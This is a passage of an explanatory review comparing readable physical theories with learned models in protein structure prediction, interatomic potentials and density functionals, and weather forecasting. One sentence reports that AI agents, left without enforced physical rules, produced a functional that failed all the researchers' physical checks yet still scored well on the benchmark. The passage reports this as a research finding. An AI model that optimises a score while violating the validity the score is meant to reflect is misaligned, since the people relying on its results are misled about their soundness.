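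Predictions were worse on other tasks. The structures of antibodies bound to their targets remained hard to predict, perhaps because the two partners haven't evolved together and so have no record of paired mutations. For RNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found deep learning no better than traditional methods, and both did badly unless someone had already solved a related structure. They think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins. The group with the best RNA results and the group with the most impressive antibody results both combined a traditional method with deep learning.

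In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, it outperformed physics-based methods at predicting how strongly drugs bind, and did well on molecules very unlike its training data. IsoDDE is opaque in an additional sense, because Isomorphic hasn't disclosed how it works. ESMFold2 followed in May, and its developers used it to build an open atlas that greatly increases the number of proteins with predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

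CASP (2026) focused its 17th round on areas where deep learning had struggled, such as antibodies, nucleic acids and proteins with more than one shape. In the results, released at the end of November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's program, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses among their outputs. We can't tell from rankings alone whether accuracy has risen above the 2024 level.

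Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, notes that general-purpose AI models now beat the best automated methods from the early CASP rounds, but argues that they do so by remembering proteins. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much less well when they couldn't.

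### Disrupting the binding site

A network could predict structures well because it has learned something equivalent to the force field, or because it recognises families of proteins it has seen before. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by altering a protein in a way that should change its structure and checking whether the prediction changes.

Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that line the pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so can't hold ATP. AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks all still predicted ATP in the same place. They then used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket completely. Two of the networks still put ATP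 inside, and some of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

They repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, adding a third version in which they swapped each amino acid for one with very different properties. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligand positions that AlphaFold 3 had originally got right stayed the same. Its confidence scores were little help in identifying these cases. Among complexes that scored above 80, AlphaFold 3 found the natural position 78% of the time with the normal protein, and still put the ligand there 42% to 52% of the time after the disruption.

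A force field would respond to these changes automatically, because the sum would no longer include the charges that held ATP. The networks have had little opportunity to learn what failed binding looks like, because the Protein Data Bank mostly contains ligands that do bind. A co-folding program also has to put the ligand somewhere. The networks did respond to some changes, however. When Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket, the network Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first methyl group, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

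In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins. They chose substitutions that should disrupt the structure as much as possible, such as replacing a small oily amino acid with a large water-loving one. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for trusting a prediction.

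Nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, so their true structures are unknown. Some natural proteins share a fold even though most of their amino acids differ, but those proteins have survived selection, while Feldman and colleagues picked changes that should be ruinous. AlphaFold 3 also takes related natural sequences as input, and these probably still indicate the original fold. The first version of ESMFold, which uses only the protein's own sequence, changed its predictions much sooner.

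AlphaFold 3 was just as unlikely to change its predictions for proteins with no close relative in its training data as for those with one. Memorisation of individual proteins can't explain the result for the first group, although the model may have matched them to folds in its training data.

### Proteins with two shapes

Under Anfinsen's hypothesis, each protein has one preferred shape in given conditions, but perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch between two quite different folds. One end of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control genes, is a bundle of helices until RfaH binds the right partners, when it refolds into a sheet. Both shapes follow from the same physics, so a network that had learned the physics should predict both.

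Lee and Porter describe a test on 92 such proteins whose two shapes were both in AlphaFold's training data. In about 300,000 predictions, versions of AlphaFold found the second shape for 35% of these proteins. Among seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, they found it for one.

Other researchers, led by Hannah Wayment-Steele, think AlphaFold 2 can use evolutionary information to predict a protein's second shape. They divided the protein's related sequences into clusters and found that some clusters led AlphaFold 2 to one shape and some to the other. It succeeded less often when they scrambled the evidence of paired mutations. Lee and Porter reply that both shapes were in AlphaFold 2's training data, so a cluster might have led it to reproduce a shape it had memorized. They gave 12 of the clusters to CFold, a network with the same architecture whose training data left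 out alternative shapes. None of its 1,200 predictions matched either experimental shape.

CFold was trained on less data, so it may be a weaker network in general. Still, it found 57% of alternative shapes in a broader test, mostly ones that required small or moderate movements. The networks seem to predict the movement of a hinge or a loop much better than a complete change of fold.

### Signs of learned physics

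Some of the evidence points the other way. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested programs on 489 unpublished structures of small molecules attached to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. These are the shares of ligands that each program placed within 2 Å of the right position:

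| Program | Correct |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (docking) | 40% |

AlphaFold 3 did no better on ligands that resembled its training data than on unfamiliar ones, so it had learned something about how molecules fit Mac1. The test covers only one protein, and it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar proteins because up to 326 other Mac1 structures were public before the networks' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 mostly failed to predict changes in the protein itself. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which the ligand had pushed a loop open by about 8 Å.

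The 30-point gap is one estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using a legible theory for this task, but it is probably too high. DOCK3.7 used a rough energy formula and kept the protein rigid, so it is a fast approximation to the physical theory, and a fuller calculation could be more accurate.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, estimated how often Boltz-2, an open-source relative of AlphaFold 3, produces each possible shape of a molecule. A shape with a probability of one in 40,000 would take about 40,000 ordinary runs to appear. Hasyim instead reran the later part of each run with slightly altered random noise, steered the results towards rare shapes, and corrected for the steering when calculating the probabilities.

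Chignolin, the smallest protein in the Anton table, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but in Boltz-2 it was outside the folded state only 0.0025% of the time. Boltz-2 predicted the right structure but greatly overestimated its stability. At room temperature, the error is equivalent to about 6 kilocalories per mole, as much as the entire stability of some proteins.

Boltz-2 did better with p38α, a protein with two pockets. Given one drug-like molecule, it put the molecule in the main pocket. When Hasyim added a second molecule that also fits there, the second took the main pocket and the first moved to the other, as in experiments. Boltz-2 and a force field also gave similar energy profiles for the first molecule sliding out of its pocket. But the training data included structures much like these, so the result may reflect both physics and memorization. For another protein,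 Src, Boltz-2 never produced the active shape, but the parts that varied most in its predictions were those that move when the protein becomes active.

Mehta studied the inner workings of AlphaFold 2 by reducing the weights in its first few Evoformer blocks by a quarter and slightly blurring them. The model usually still predicted ubiquitin's structure correctly. As Mehta weakened more blocks, the predicted structure lost its contacts in the order that decades of folding experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced broken chains instead. This order is surprising because AlphaFold 2's designers trained it only on finished structures. However, the positive result comes from ubiquitin alone, and the same method did not reveal the second fold of KaiB, a fold-switching protein from a bacterial body clock.

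The networks have probably learned both a good deal about which arrangements of atoms are plausible and a strong preference for structures in their training data. High accuracy on natural proteins doesn't show how much each contributes, just as accurate orbits didn't show that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned gravity. The mixture hardly matters to a biologist who wants the structure of a natural protein, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a mutation will do.

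### A short rule for folding speed

While structure has resisted short formulas, the speed of folding has a surprisingly simple one. Small proteins take anything from microseconds to seconds to fold. Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact order, transition state placement and the refolding rates of single domain proteins*, compared these speeds with a measure of the finished shape:

contact order = (1/(L·N)) × Σ (separation along the chain)

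The sum covers all N pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, and L is the length of the chain. Consider a simplified protein with 100 amino acids and four contacts. If the paired amino acids are 4, 4, 8 and 24 places apart in the chain, the average separation is 10 and the contact order is 0.10. If they are 4, 16, 24 and 36 places apart, the contact order is 0.20. Bundles of helices tend to have low values because each turn of a helix touches the next. Sheets have higher values because they often join distant parts of the chain.

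Across about a dozen small proteins, those with a lower contact order folded faster. The correlation between contact order and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of about 0.8, so this one number accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation. Chain length alone had no significant effect. Contact order plausibly matters because bringing distant parts of the chain together restricts it more than joining neighbours does, which makes the first stages of folding less likely.

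Contact order leaves out almost everything in the force field, including which amino acids the protein contains. It works because folding speed, unlike structure, depends mainly on the overall layout of the fold. But it can't predict the effect of a single mutation that makes a protein fold several times faster or slower without altering its shape. For larger proteins that fold in stages, length is a better predictor. Calculating contact order also requires already knowing the structure, which now often comes from AlphaFold.

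## Atoms and materials: formulas, quantum calculations and learned potentials

The quantum physics behind protein folding also governs metals, crystals and chemical reactions. The basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is short, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Researchers who want to know how a metal bends or how fast a reaction runs need a quicker way to calculate the energy of a set of atoms. They can use a hand-written formula, an approximate quantum calculation or a neural network. All three estimate the same quantity, so we can compare legible and opaque methods more directly here than in most sciences.

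### Formulas for argon and copper

A protein force field is one kind of *interatomic potential*, the general name for a function that gives atoms' energy from their positions. One part of it, the weak attraction and strong repulsion between unbonded atoms, is enough on its own to describe argon. This part is called the Lennard-Jones potential. With distances in ångströms and energies in electronvolts, the version for argon is:

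energy = Σ (49,304/r¹² − 34.88/r⁶)

The sum covers each atom and all its neighbours. Anyone with a calculator can work out that two argon atoms are most stable 3.76 Å apart.

The formula treats each pair of atoms separately. That works badly for metals, where atoms share electrons and each bond gets weaker as an atom gains neighbours. The *embedded-atom* form allows for this:

energy of an atom = Σ φ(r) + F(Σ ρ(r))

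Here φ is mainly the repulsion from each neighbour, ρ is the electron density that neighbour adds around the atom, and F is the energy of placing the atom in the total density. In the Sutton–Chen version for copper, φ is 644.52/r⁹, ρ is 527.62/r⁶ and F is minus the square root of the total density. Twelve equally distant neighbours therefore attract an atom only about 3.5 (√12) times as strongly as one does.

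These formulas are very fast. Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Fast, accurate, and transferable many-body interatomic potentials by symbolic regression*, timed a detailed embedded-atom model of copper at 3 microseconds per atom per step. At that speed, simulating a million atoms for a million steps takes about 35 days. This model reproduces copper's three elastic constants, which measure its stiffness, to within 0.5%, but its designers had fitted it to those constants. Embedded-atom models do much worse on surfaces. Those fitted to quantum calculations underestimate the energy of copper surfaces by 40–50%.

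### Density functional theory

*Density functional theory* (DFT) replaces the full description of every electron with the electron density, which is how much electron there is at each point in space. It divides the energy into four parts:

energy = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion between electrons + exchange-correlation energy

The first three have known expressions. The fourth corrects for the quantum effects that the others leave out. An exact rule for it exists and is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody knows what it is. Researchers have proposed more than 200 approximations to it, called *exchange-correlation functionals*.

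A chemist can read the equations of DFT and, with most functionals, the formula for the approximated term. The calculation also produces a map of the electrons, which shows where bonds form. But its cost grows roughly with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as long. Many of the more accurate functionals add a quantity called exact exchange, which raises the factor to 16. (Chemists call these "hybrid functionals", but they usually contain no neural network.)

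Chemists would like errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), because reaction rates are very sensitive to energy:

rate ∝ e^(−barrier/RT)

The barrier is the energy that molecules need to react. At 25°C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4. An error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160.

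### How a learned potential works

A learned potential is a neural network or other flexible model that researchers train to reproduce DFT results. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced the standard design in 2007. It works as follows:

1. The model treats the total energy as a sum over atoms, and each atom's share depends only on its surroundings, often out to 5 or 6 Å.
2. It describes those surroundings in a way that respects symmetry. Turning the whole material around or swapping two identical atoms can't change the energy, so early models used distances and angles, which stay the same. Many newer ones also use arrows that turn with the material.
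3. A network converts each description into an energy, and the program adds these up.
4. The force on an atom is minus the gradient of the total energy, that is, how fast the energy falls as the atom moves in each direction.

Forces also provide most of the training data. One DFT calculation on 32 atoms gives a single energy but 96 components of force.

A learned potential has the errors of the DFT calculations it was trained on, plus some of its own. We can inspect each atom's share of the energy, but many ways of dividing the total fit equally well, so the shares have no clear physical meaning.

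| Method | What a person can read | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | Every term | A few per cent or less on fitted properties, up to 50% on others | Microseconds per atom per step |
| DFT | The equations, usually the functional, and a map of the electrons | Roughly 1–8 kcal/mol for reaction barriers | Grows with the cube or fourth power of size |
| Learned potential | Very little | Close to DFT's on familiar structures | Typically 100–1,000 times a hand-written formula's |

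*Generalizability of Functional Forms for Interatomic Potential Models Discovered by Symbolic Regression* (2022) estimates that the 35-day copper simulation would take about 10 to 100 years on the same hardware.

### Universal potentials

Early learned potentials covered one material at a time. *Universal* potentials cover most of the periodic table, so a researcher can use one on a new crystal without training it first. The best-known comparison, Matbench Discovery, tests how well each model predicts which of about 250,000 candidate crystals are stable according to DFT. Its main score, F1, penalises both false alarms and missed stable crystals, with a maximum of 1. Early universal potentials such as CHGNet scored around 0.6. In 2025, Meta's eSEN-30M-OAM reached about 0.93, with an average energy error of about 18 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, or 0.4 kcal/mol. Newer models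 have probably improved on that.

A potential that scores well on predicting stability doesn't necessarily predict forces accurately. In 2024, Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, systematically underestimated the curvature of the energy surface, which is how steeply the energy rises as atoms move away from their resting positions. This made the simulated materials too soft. Vibration frequencies depend on the square root of the curvature, so if the curvature is 20% too low, the frequencies are about 11% too low. The training data came mostly from atoms near their resting positions, and a very small amount of extra training on other arrangements corrected much of the error. Matbench Discovery has since added a test of heat conduction, which depends on this curvature.

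### Searching for a copper formula

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a computer could find a better short formula. Their program combined arithmetic, powers and sums over neighbours, and favoured formulas that were accurate, fast and simple. Given data generated by the Lennard-Jones and Sutton–Chen formulas, it recovered both. They then trained it on 75 DFT snapshots of 32 copper atoms. One of the formulas it found, GP1, is:

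energy of an atom = Σ (r^(10.21 − 5.47r) − 0.21^r) + 0.97/(Σ 0.33^r)

Each sum also contains a factor that fades out distant neighbours. The table compares GP1 and a second formula, GP2, with two hand-written ones. Size is the number of nodes in the formula's tree.

| Formula | Size | Largest error in elastic constants | Average error in surface energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton–Chen | 15 | 29% | Not reported |
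| GP1 | 21 | 7% | 8% |
| GP2 | 28 | 1.2% | 13% |
| Detailed embedded-atom model | 158 | 0.5% | About 30% |

The elastic constants are a weak test because the researchers used them to choose GP1 and GP2 from the program's results. The surface energies are a better test because the training data contained no surfaces.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared their formulas with an earlier neural network for copper. The network was trained on 554,187 atomic surroundings, while GP1 and GP2 were trained on 2,400. The formulas were about as accurate as the network for many properties of solid copper. For the energy needed to remove one atom from the crystal, the network was off by 146 meV, GP1 by 138 and GP2 by 2. The network was much more accurate for surfaces, but its training data included tens of thousands of slabs and clusters. When the researchers added surfaces to their own training data,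 the program found a formula with a surface error of 7%.

So for solid copper, a legible formula lost almost no accuracy compared with that network. A modern learned potential would be a harder test.

Readers can also find flaws in GP1 by inspecting the formula, even though nobody has derived one part of it, a distance raised to a power that itself depends on distance. The last term divides by a sum over neighbours. If an atom drifts away from all the others, the sum goes to zero and the energy to infinity, so GP1 can't describe copper evaporating. Finding a similar flaw in a neural network would take many test calculations.

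*Generalizability of Functional Forms*, from the same research group, reports that the copper formulas also work well for silver, nickel and palladium once refitted. These metals are chemically similar to copper, and their energy depends mostly on the distances between atoms. In silicon or carbon, the energy also depends on the angles between bonds, which the search didn't include.

Rival formulas for the same data also arise in copper. Jacobson and colleagues searched repeatedly for a formula for the energy of the boundary between two copper crystals, using 96 simulated boundaries. The resulting formulas combined roots, logarithms and waves in quite different ways, and their R² on held-out data ranged from about 0.60 to 0.93.

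### Defects in thin materials

Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, compared formulas with neural networks on sheets a few atoms thick that contain missing or substituted atoms. They assumed that defects interact only in pairs and looked for a formula for each kind of pair. For a missing molybdenum atom and a missing sulphur atom in molybdenum disulphide (MoS₂), they found:

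energy per defect = 4.895 + [cos(0.5)·cos(8 − 2x) − 1]·x²·e^(−x)

Here x is the distance between the defects. The bracket is always negative, so the formula implies that the two defects lower each other's energy, by an amount that rises and falls with distance and eventually fades. Electrons form similar ripples around an impurity, which suggests a mechanism that physicists could test.

The table gives the average error in energy per defect, in meV. The network in the last column is the most accurate of those tested, and takes only the defects as input, not the rest of the sheet.

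| Material | Defects per sample | Formulas | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoS₂ | Up to 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tungsten diselenide | Up to 3 | 30 | 6 |
| MoS₂ | 4–25 | 50 | 23 |
| Tungsten diselenide | 4–25 | 74 | 23 |
| Indium selenide | 4–25 | 70 | 35 |
| Gallium selenide | 4–25 | 98 | 48 |
| Boron nitride | 4–25 | 295 | 127 |

The formulas were as accurate as the network when MoS₂ had few defects, but had two to three times its error in crowded samples, where groups of three or more defects affect one another. Part of that gap may come from the training data, since the formulas were fitted only to samples with two defects. Even so, the formulas were more accurate than every network that took the full list of atoms as input.

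### Human, evolved and neural functionals

Researchers have also replaced the approximated term in DFT with a neural network. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Skala, a Microsoft functional with about 385,000 parameters, trained on roughly 400,000 accurately calculated energy differences. The rest of the calculation is ordinary DFT, so the result is a hybrid model with one opaque term.

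The table compares Skala with three human-designed functionals. The overall error is a weighted average over GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 tests on molecules. The barrier error comes from one of those tests, and the last column converts it into an error in the reaction rate at 25°C.

| Functional | Overall error (kcal/mol) | Barrier error (kcal/mol) | Rate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
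| revPBE | 8.35 | 7.84 | 560,000 |
| B97M-V | 5.56 | 4.15 | 1,100 |
| ωB97M-V (uses exact exchange) | 3.23 | 1.33 | 9 |
| Skala | 2.80 | 1.75 | 19 |

If revPBE is the baseline and Skala is the best achievable, ωB97M-V has a completeness of (8.35 − 3.23)/(8.35 − 2.80), or 0.92, while B97M-V, which doesn't use exact exchange, has only 0.50. A chemist who accepts a longer calculation can therefore keep a readable functional and lose little accuracy. In timings by Luise and colleagues, functionals with exact exchange took about three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate this part of the energy.

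The gap varies a lot between kinds of molecule. On a set of artificial molecules, Skala's error was 2.57 kcal/mol and ωB97M-V's was 14.52, though Skala's training data included other molecules of that general kind. For different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error was 8.16, while that of B3LYP, a functional from the 1990s, was 2.40.

Skala's advantage also comes partly from combining information from many points, while B97M-V calculates most of this energy from the electrons at one point at a time. When the researchers removed Skala's ability to combine points, its average error roughly doubled, which would put it close to B97M-V's. They ran this test on a smaller version of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network gains little over a good formula when both have similar inputs.

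Computers can search for readable functionals too. Ma, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving symbolic density functionals*, started from ωB97M-V and explored 29,628 variations. The best, GAS22, multiplies the exchange energy of a uniform gas of electrons by:

0.862 + 0.937u + 0.318w

Here u measures how steeply the density changes, and w compares the electrons' kinetic energy with that in a uniform gas. Two similar expressions handle correlation. In a uniform gas, u and w are zero and the factor should be 0.85, because exact exchange supplies the other 15%. GAS22 gives 0.862, so anyone can see that it slightly breaks this physical rule.

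*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) compared GAS22 with its ancestor and with O159, a 13-parameter functional that AI agents found. The first results column covers held-out reactions from MGCDB84, the database used in the searches. The second gives the relative error on part of a newer benchmark, *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (2025).

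| Functional | Found by | MGCDB84 (kcal/mol) | GSCDB137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | People | 4.31 | 1.144 |
| GAS22 | Simulated evolution | 3.59 | 1.190 |
| O159 | AI agents | 3.81 | 1.139 |

GAS22's error was 17% lower than its ancestor's on the first benchmark but 4% higher on the second. O159 did about as well as ωB97M-V on the second. Longer formulas haven't helped much so far. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents produced a functional with 50 fitted parameters, compared with 12 in ωB97M-V, but it reduced the error on MGCDB84 by only 9%. When the researchers didn't enforce physical rules, the agents' best functional failed all four of the researchers' checks but still beat ωB97M-V on the benchmark.

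No one has run all these functionals on a single benchmark, but Skala and the evolved formulas have each been compared with ωB97M-V. Skala improves on it by 13% on GMTKN55, and the formulas improve on it by similar amounts on MGCDB84. The benchmarks weight reactions differently, so we can't conclude that the formulas would match Skala.

### Functionals for solids

Skala's training data contained atoms and molecules but no solids. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested it on crystals. For 15 materials, its average error in the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, was 0.43 electronvolts. This error is much smaller than those of common functionals that need similar computation, and comparable to those of widely used functionals with exact exchange. But Skala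 consistently predicted that the atoms were too close together.

Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, used a language model to revise a readable functional, r2SCAN, without fitting it to any real molecule or solid. On a different set of 24 solids, the revision reduced the average band-gap error from 1.26 to 0.96 electronvolts. It also made the predicted spacing of atoms less accurate. A readable functional without exact exchange therefore probably still loses a good deal of accuracy on band gaps. For the spacing of atoms in a crystal, however, the original r2SCAN may be more accurate than Skala.

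## Weather and turbulence: learned forecasts and formulas for unresolved motion

Air and water also follow a short law, the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid. The parcel accelerates because of pressure differences, friction with the surrounding fluid and outside forces such as gravity. Weather forecasters add the Earth's rotation and equations for heat and moisture, and the whole set fits on a page.

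Nobody can solve these equations in full detail for the atmosphere. Air moves in eddies that range from storms thousands of kilometres across to swirls of about a millimetre, and a grid fine enough for the smallest would need about 5 × 10²⁷ points. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the most accurate physical models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the IFS has a resolution of 9 km, which is too coarse for most individual clouds. The model therefore needs *closures*, rules that approximate the effects of motion too small for the grid. Climate modellers call them subgrid parameterizations.

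### The average of a product

A model stores one average value of each quantity per grid box, but multiplying two averages can give a different result from averaging the product. Suppose half the air in a box moves east at 6 metres per second while rising at 1, and the other half moves east at 2 while sinking at 1. On average, the air moves east at 4 and doesn't rise. Multiplying the averages gives 4 × 0 = 0, as if no eastward momentum were moving upwards. The true average of the product is (6 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 2, because the faster air is rising.

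For two velocities u and v, the missing part is:

τ = average(u·v) − average(u)·average(v)

The Navier–Stokes equations contain products like this because moving air carries its own momentum. A physicist can derive an equation for τ, but it contains averages of three velocities multiplied together. The equation for those contains averages of four, and so on without end. Modelers therefore have to end the sequence with a rule that estimates the missing averages from the stored ones.

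The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky published the best-known rule in 1963. It treats the unresolved eddies as extra friction:

τᵢⱼ = −2ν·Sᵢⱼ, with ν = (CΔ)²|S|

Here i and j are directions, x is position, u is the velocity of the averaged flow, and Sᵢⱼ = ½(∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ + ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ) is the rate at which that flow deforms. |S| = √(2ΣSᵢⱼ²) is the overall rate of deformation, Δ is the grid spacing, C is a constant of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and ν is the extra viscosity. The part of τ that pushes equally in all directions is included in the pressure. If Δ is 100 metres, C is 0.17 and |S| is 0.01 per second, ν is 2.9 square metres per second, about 200,000 times the ordinary viscosity of air.

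Anyone who knows some fluid mechanics can follow Smagorinsky's formula. It always takes energy out of the averaged flow, which helps keep simulations stable. But real eddies sometimes return energy to larger motions, a process called *backscatter*, which the formula can't represent.

In 2026, AI systems helped settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite, in finite time. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November that this can happen without any outside force.

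These proofs have little bearing on closures, because they concern special flows that mathematicians construct to make the equations break down, whereas a closure has to capture the average effect of ordinary turbulence. Forecast models also don't solve the bare equations. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in the 1960s that equations with extra viscosity like Smagorinsky's have a unique solution for all time.

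### Forecasting without the equations

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather without solving fluid equations. It takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction as input for the following step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Each snapshot contains 227 quantities at about a million points.

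*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a network with 36.7 million parameters, trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. Training minimised the mean squared error, at first over one forecast step and eventually over 12. The network produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than HRES, then ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. For the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere, its errors were about 7–14% lower. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, which was given little weight in GraphCast's training.

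Minimising squared error also favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast of 20 for both towns has a squared error of 400 at each. A forecast of 40 for one town and 0 for the other has an average squared error of 800, even though it describes a storm that could happen. When Lam and colleagues blurred each set of forecasts by the amount that minimised its error, GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its advantage.

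GenCast deals with this by producing many possible forecasts. It uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to turn random noise into a plausible snapshot 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on weather from 1979 to 2018 and compared sets of 50 forecasts with ECMWF's physical ensemble, ENS. They used the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

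score = average|X − y| − ½·average|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are forecasts drawn from the set and y is what happened. If the set contains 10°C and 14°C and the actual temperature is 12°C, the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. A single forecast of 10°C would score 2. GenCast scored better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations. The largest gains, often for surface conditions in the first few days, were 10–30%. Both comparisons left out rainfall because the researchers didn't trust the reference data for it.

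DeepMind's next model, FGN, which appears in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), improved on GenCast in nearly every combination.

### What forecasting services run in 2026

ECMWF now issues forecasts from its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS errors are typically 5–15% lower than IFS errors for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. For rainfall, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it underestimates their strength. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km, and ECMWF still considers the IFS indispensable for fine detail. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026.

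The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced learned models in December 2025. The main one is a Google DeepMind model that NOAA retrained, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. In early tests, the learned ensemble stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physical one, as insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports. An ensemble combining learned and physical forecasts consistently beat either alone. This may be because the physical model captures something that the network misses, or simply because the two make different mistakes, which partly cancel.

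ECMWF's figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by relying on the physical model. Suppose the typical temperature error is 3°C when forecasting the seasonal average, 1.5°C with the IFS, and 10% less than that, or 1.35°C, with AIFS. The completeness of the IFS would then be (3 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.35), or 0.91. A meteorologist can read each equation and closure in the IFS, but the model as a whole isn't legible, as with a whole-cell simulation.

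### Training on data that physics helped produce

The historical weather these networks learn from is mostly not raw observation. It comes from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with short forecasts from a physical model. For a single temperature, the calculation is:

estimate = forecast + K·(observation − forecast), with K = F/(F + O)

F and O are the expected squared errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C with F = 1 and a thermometer reads 12°C with O = 4, then K is 0.2 and the estimate is 10.4°C. ECMWF does this for millions of values at once and uses the physical model to carry information from places with many observations to places with few.

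AIFS therefore depends on the IFS. ECMWF trains it on ERA5 and more recent estimates made with the IFS, and each forecast starts from an IFS estimate of current conditions. The older version of AIFS made worse forecasts when ECMWF tested it on estimates from the upgraded IFS, so ECMWF had to release new versions of both on the same day.

A network may not always need this help. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that trains only on observations and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of observations. Experiments with this approach have produced skilful forecasts several days ahead, though the prototype uses only some of the available observations. For now, the success of learned forecasting is good evidence that a network can replace the forecasting calculation, but weaker evidence that meteorologists could have managed without the equations.

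### The two-week limit

No method can predict the details of the weather indefinitely, because small errors in the starting conditions grow. In many chaotic systems, better measurements can always extend the forecast. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this isn't true of the atmosphere, because smaller eddies change faster than larger ones.

In ordinary turbulence, an eddy half as wide changes in about 0.63 of the time (2^(−2/3)). An error in the smallest eddies spoils the next size up, then the next, until it reaches whole weather systems. If the largest systems take a time t to change, the total is at most:

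t × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7t

Halving the size of the smallest measurable eddy only adds another, shorter term to this sum. If t is five days, the total cannot exceed about two weeks. Large-scale air flow doesn't follow this scaling exactly, so the calculation is only a guide. But Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, also says that most information from the starting conditions is lost at about two weeks.

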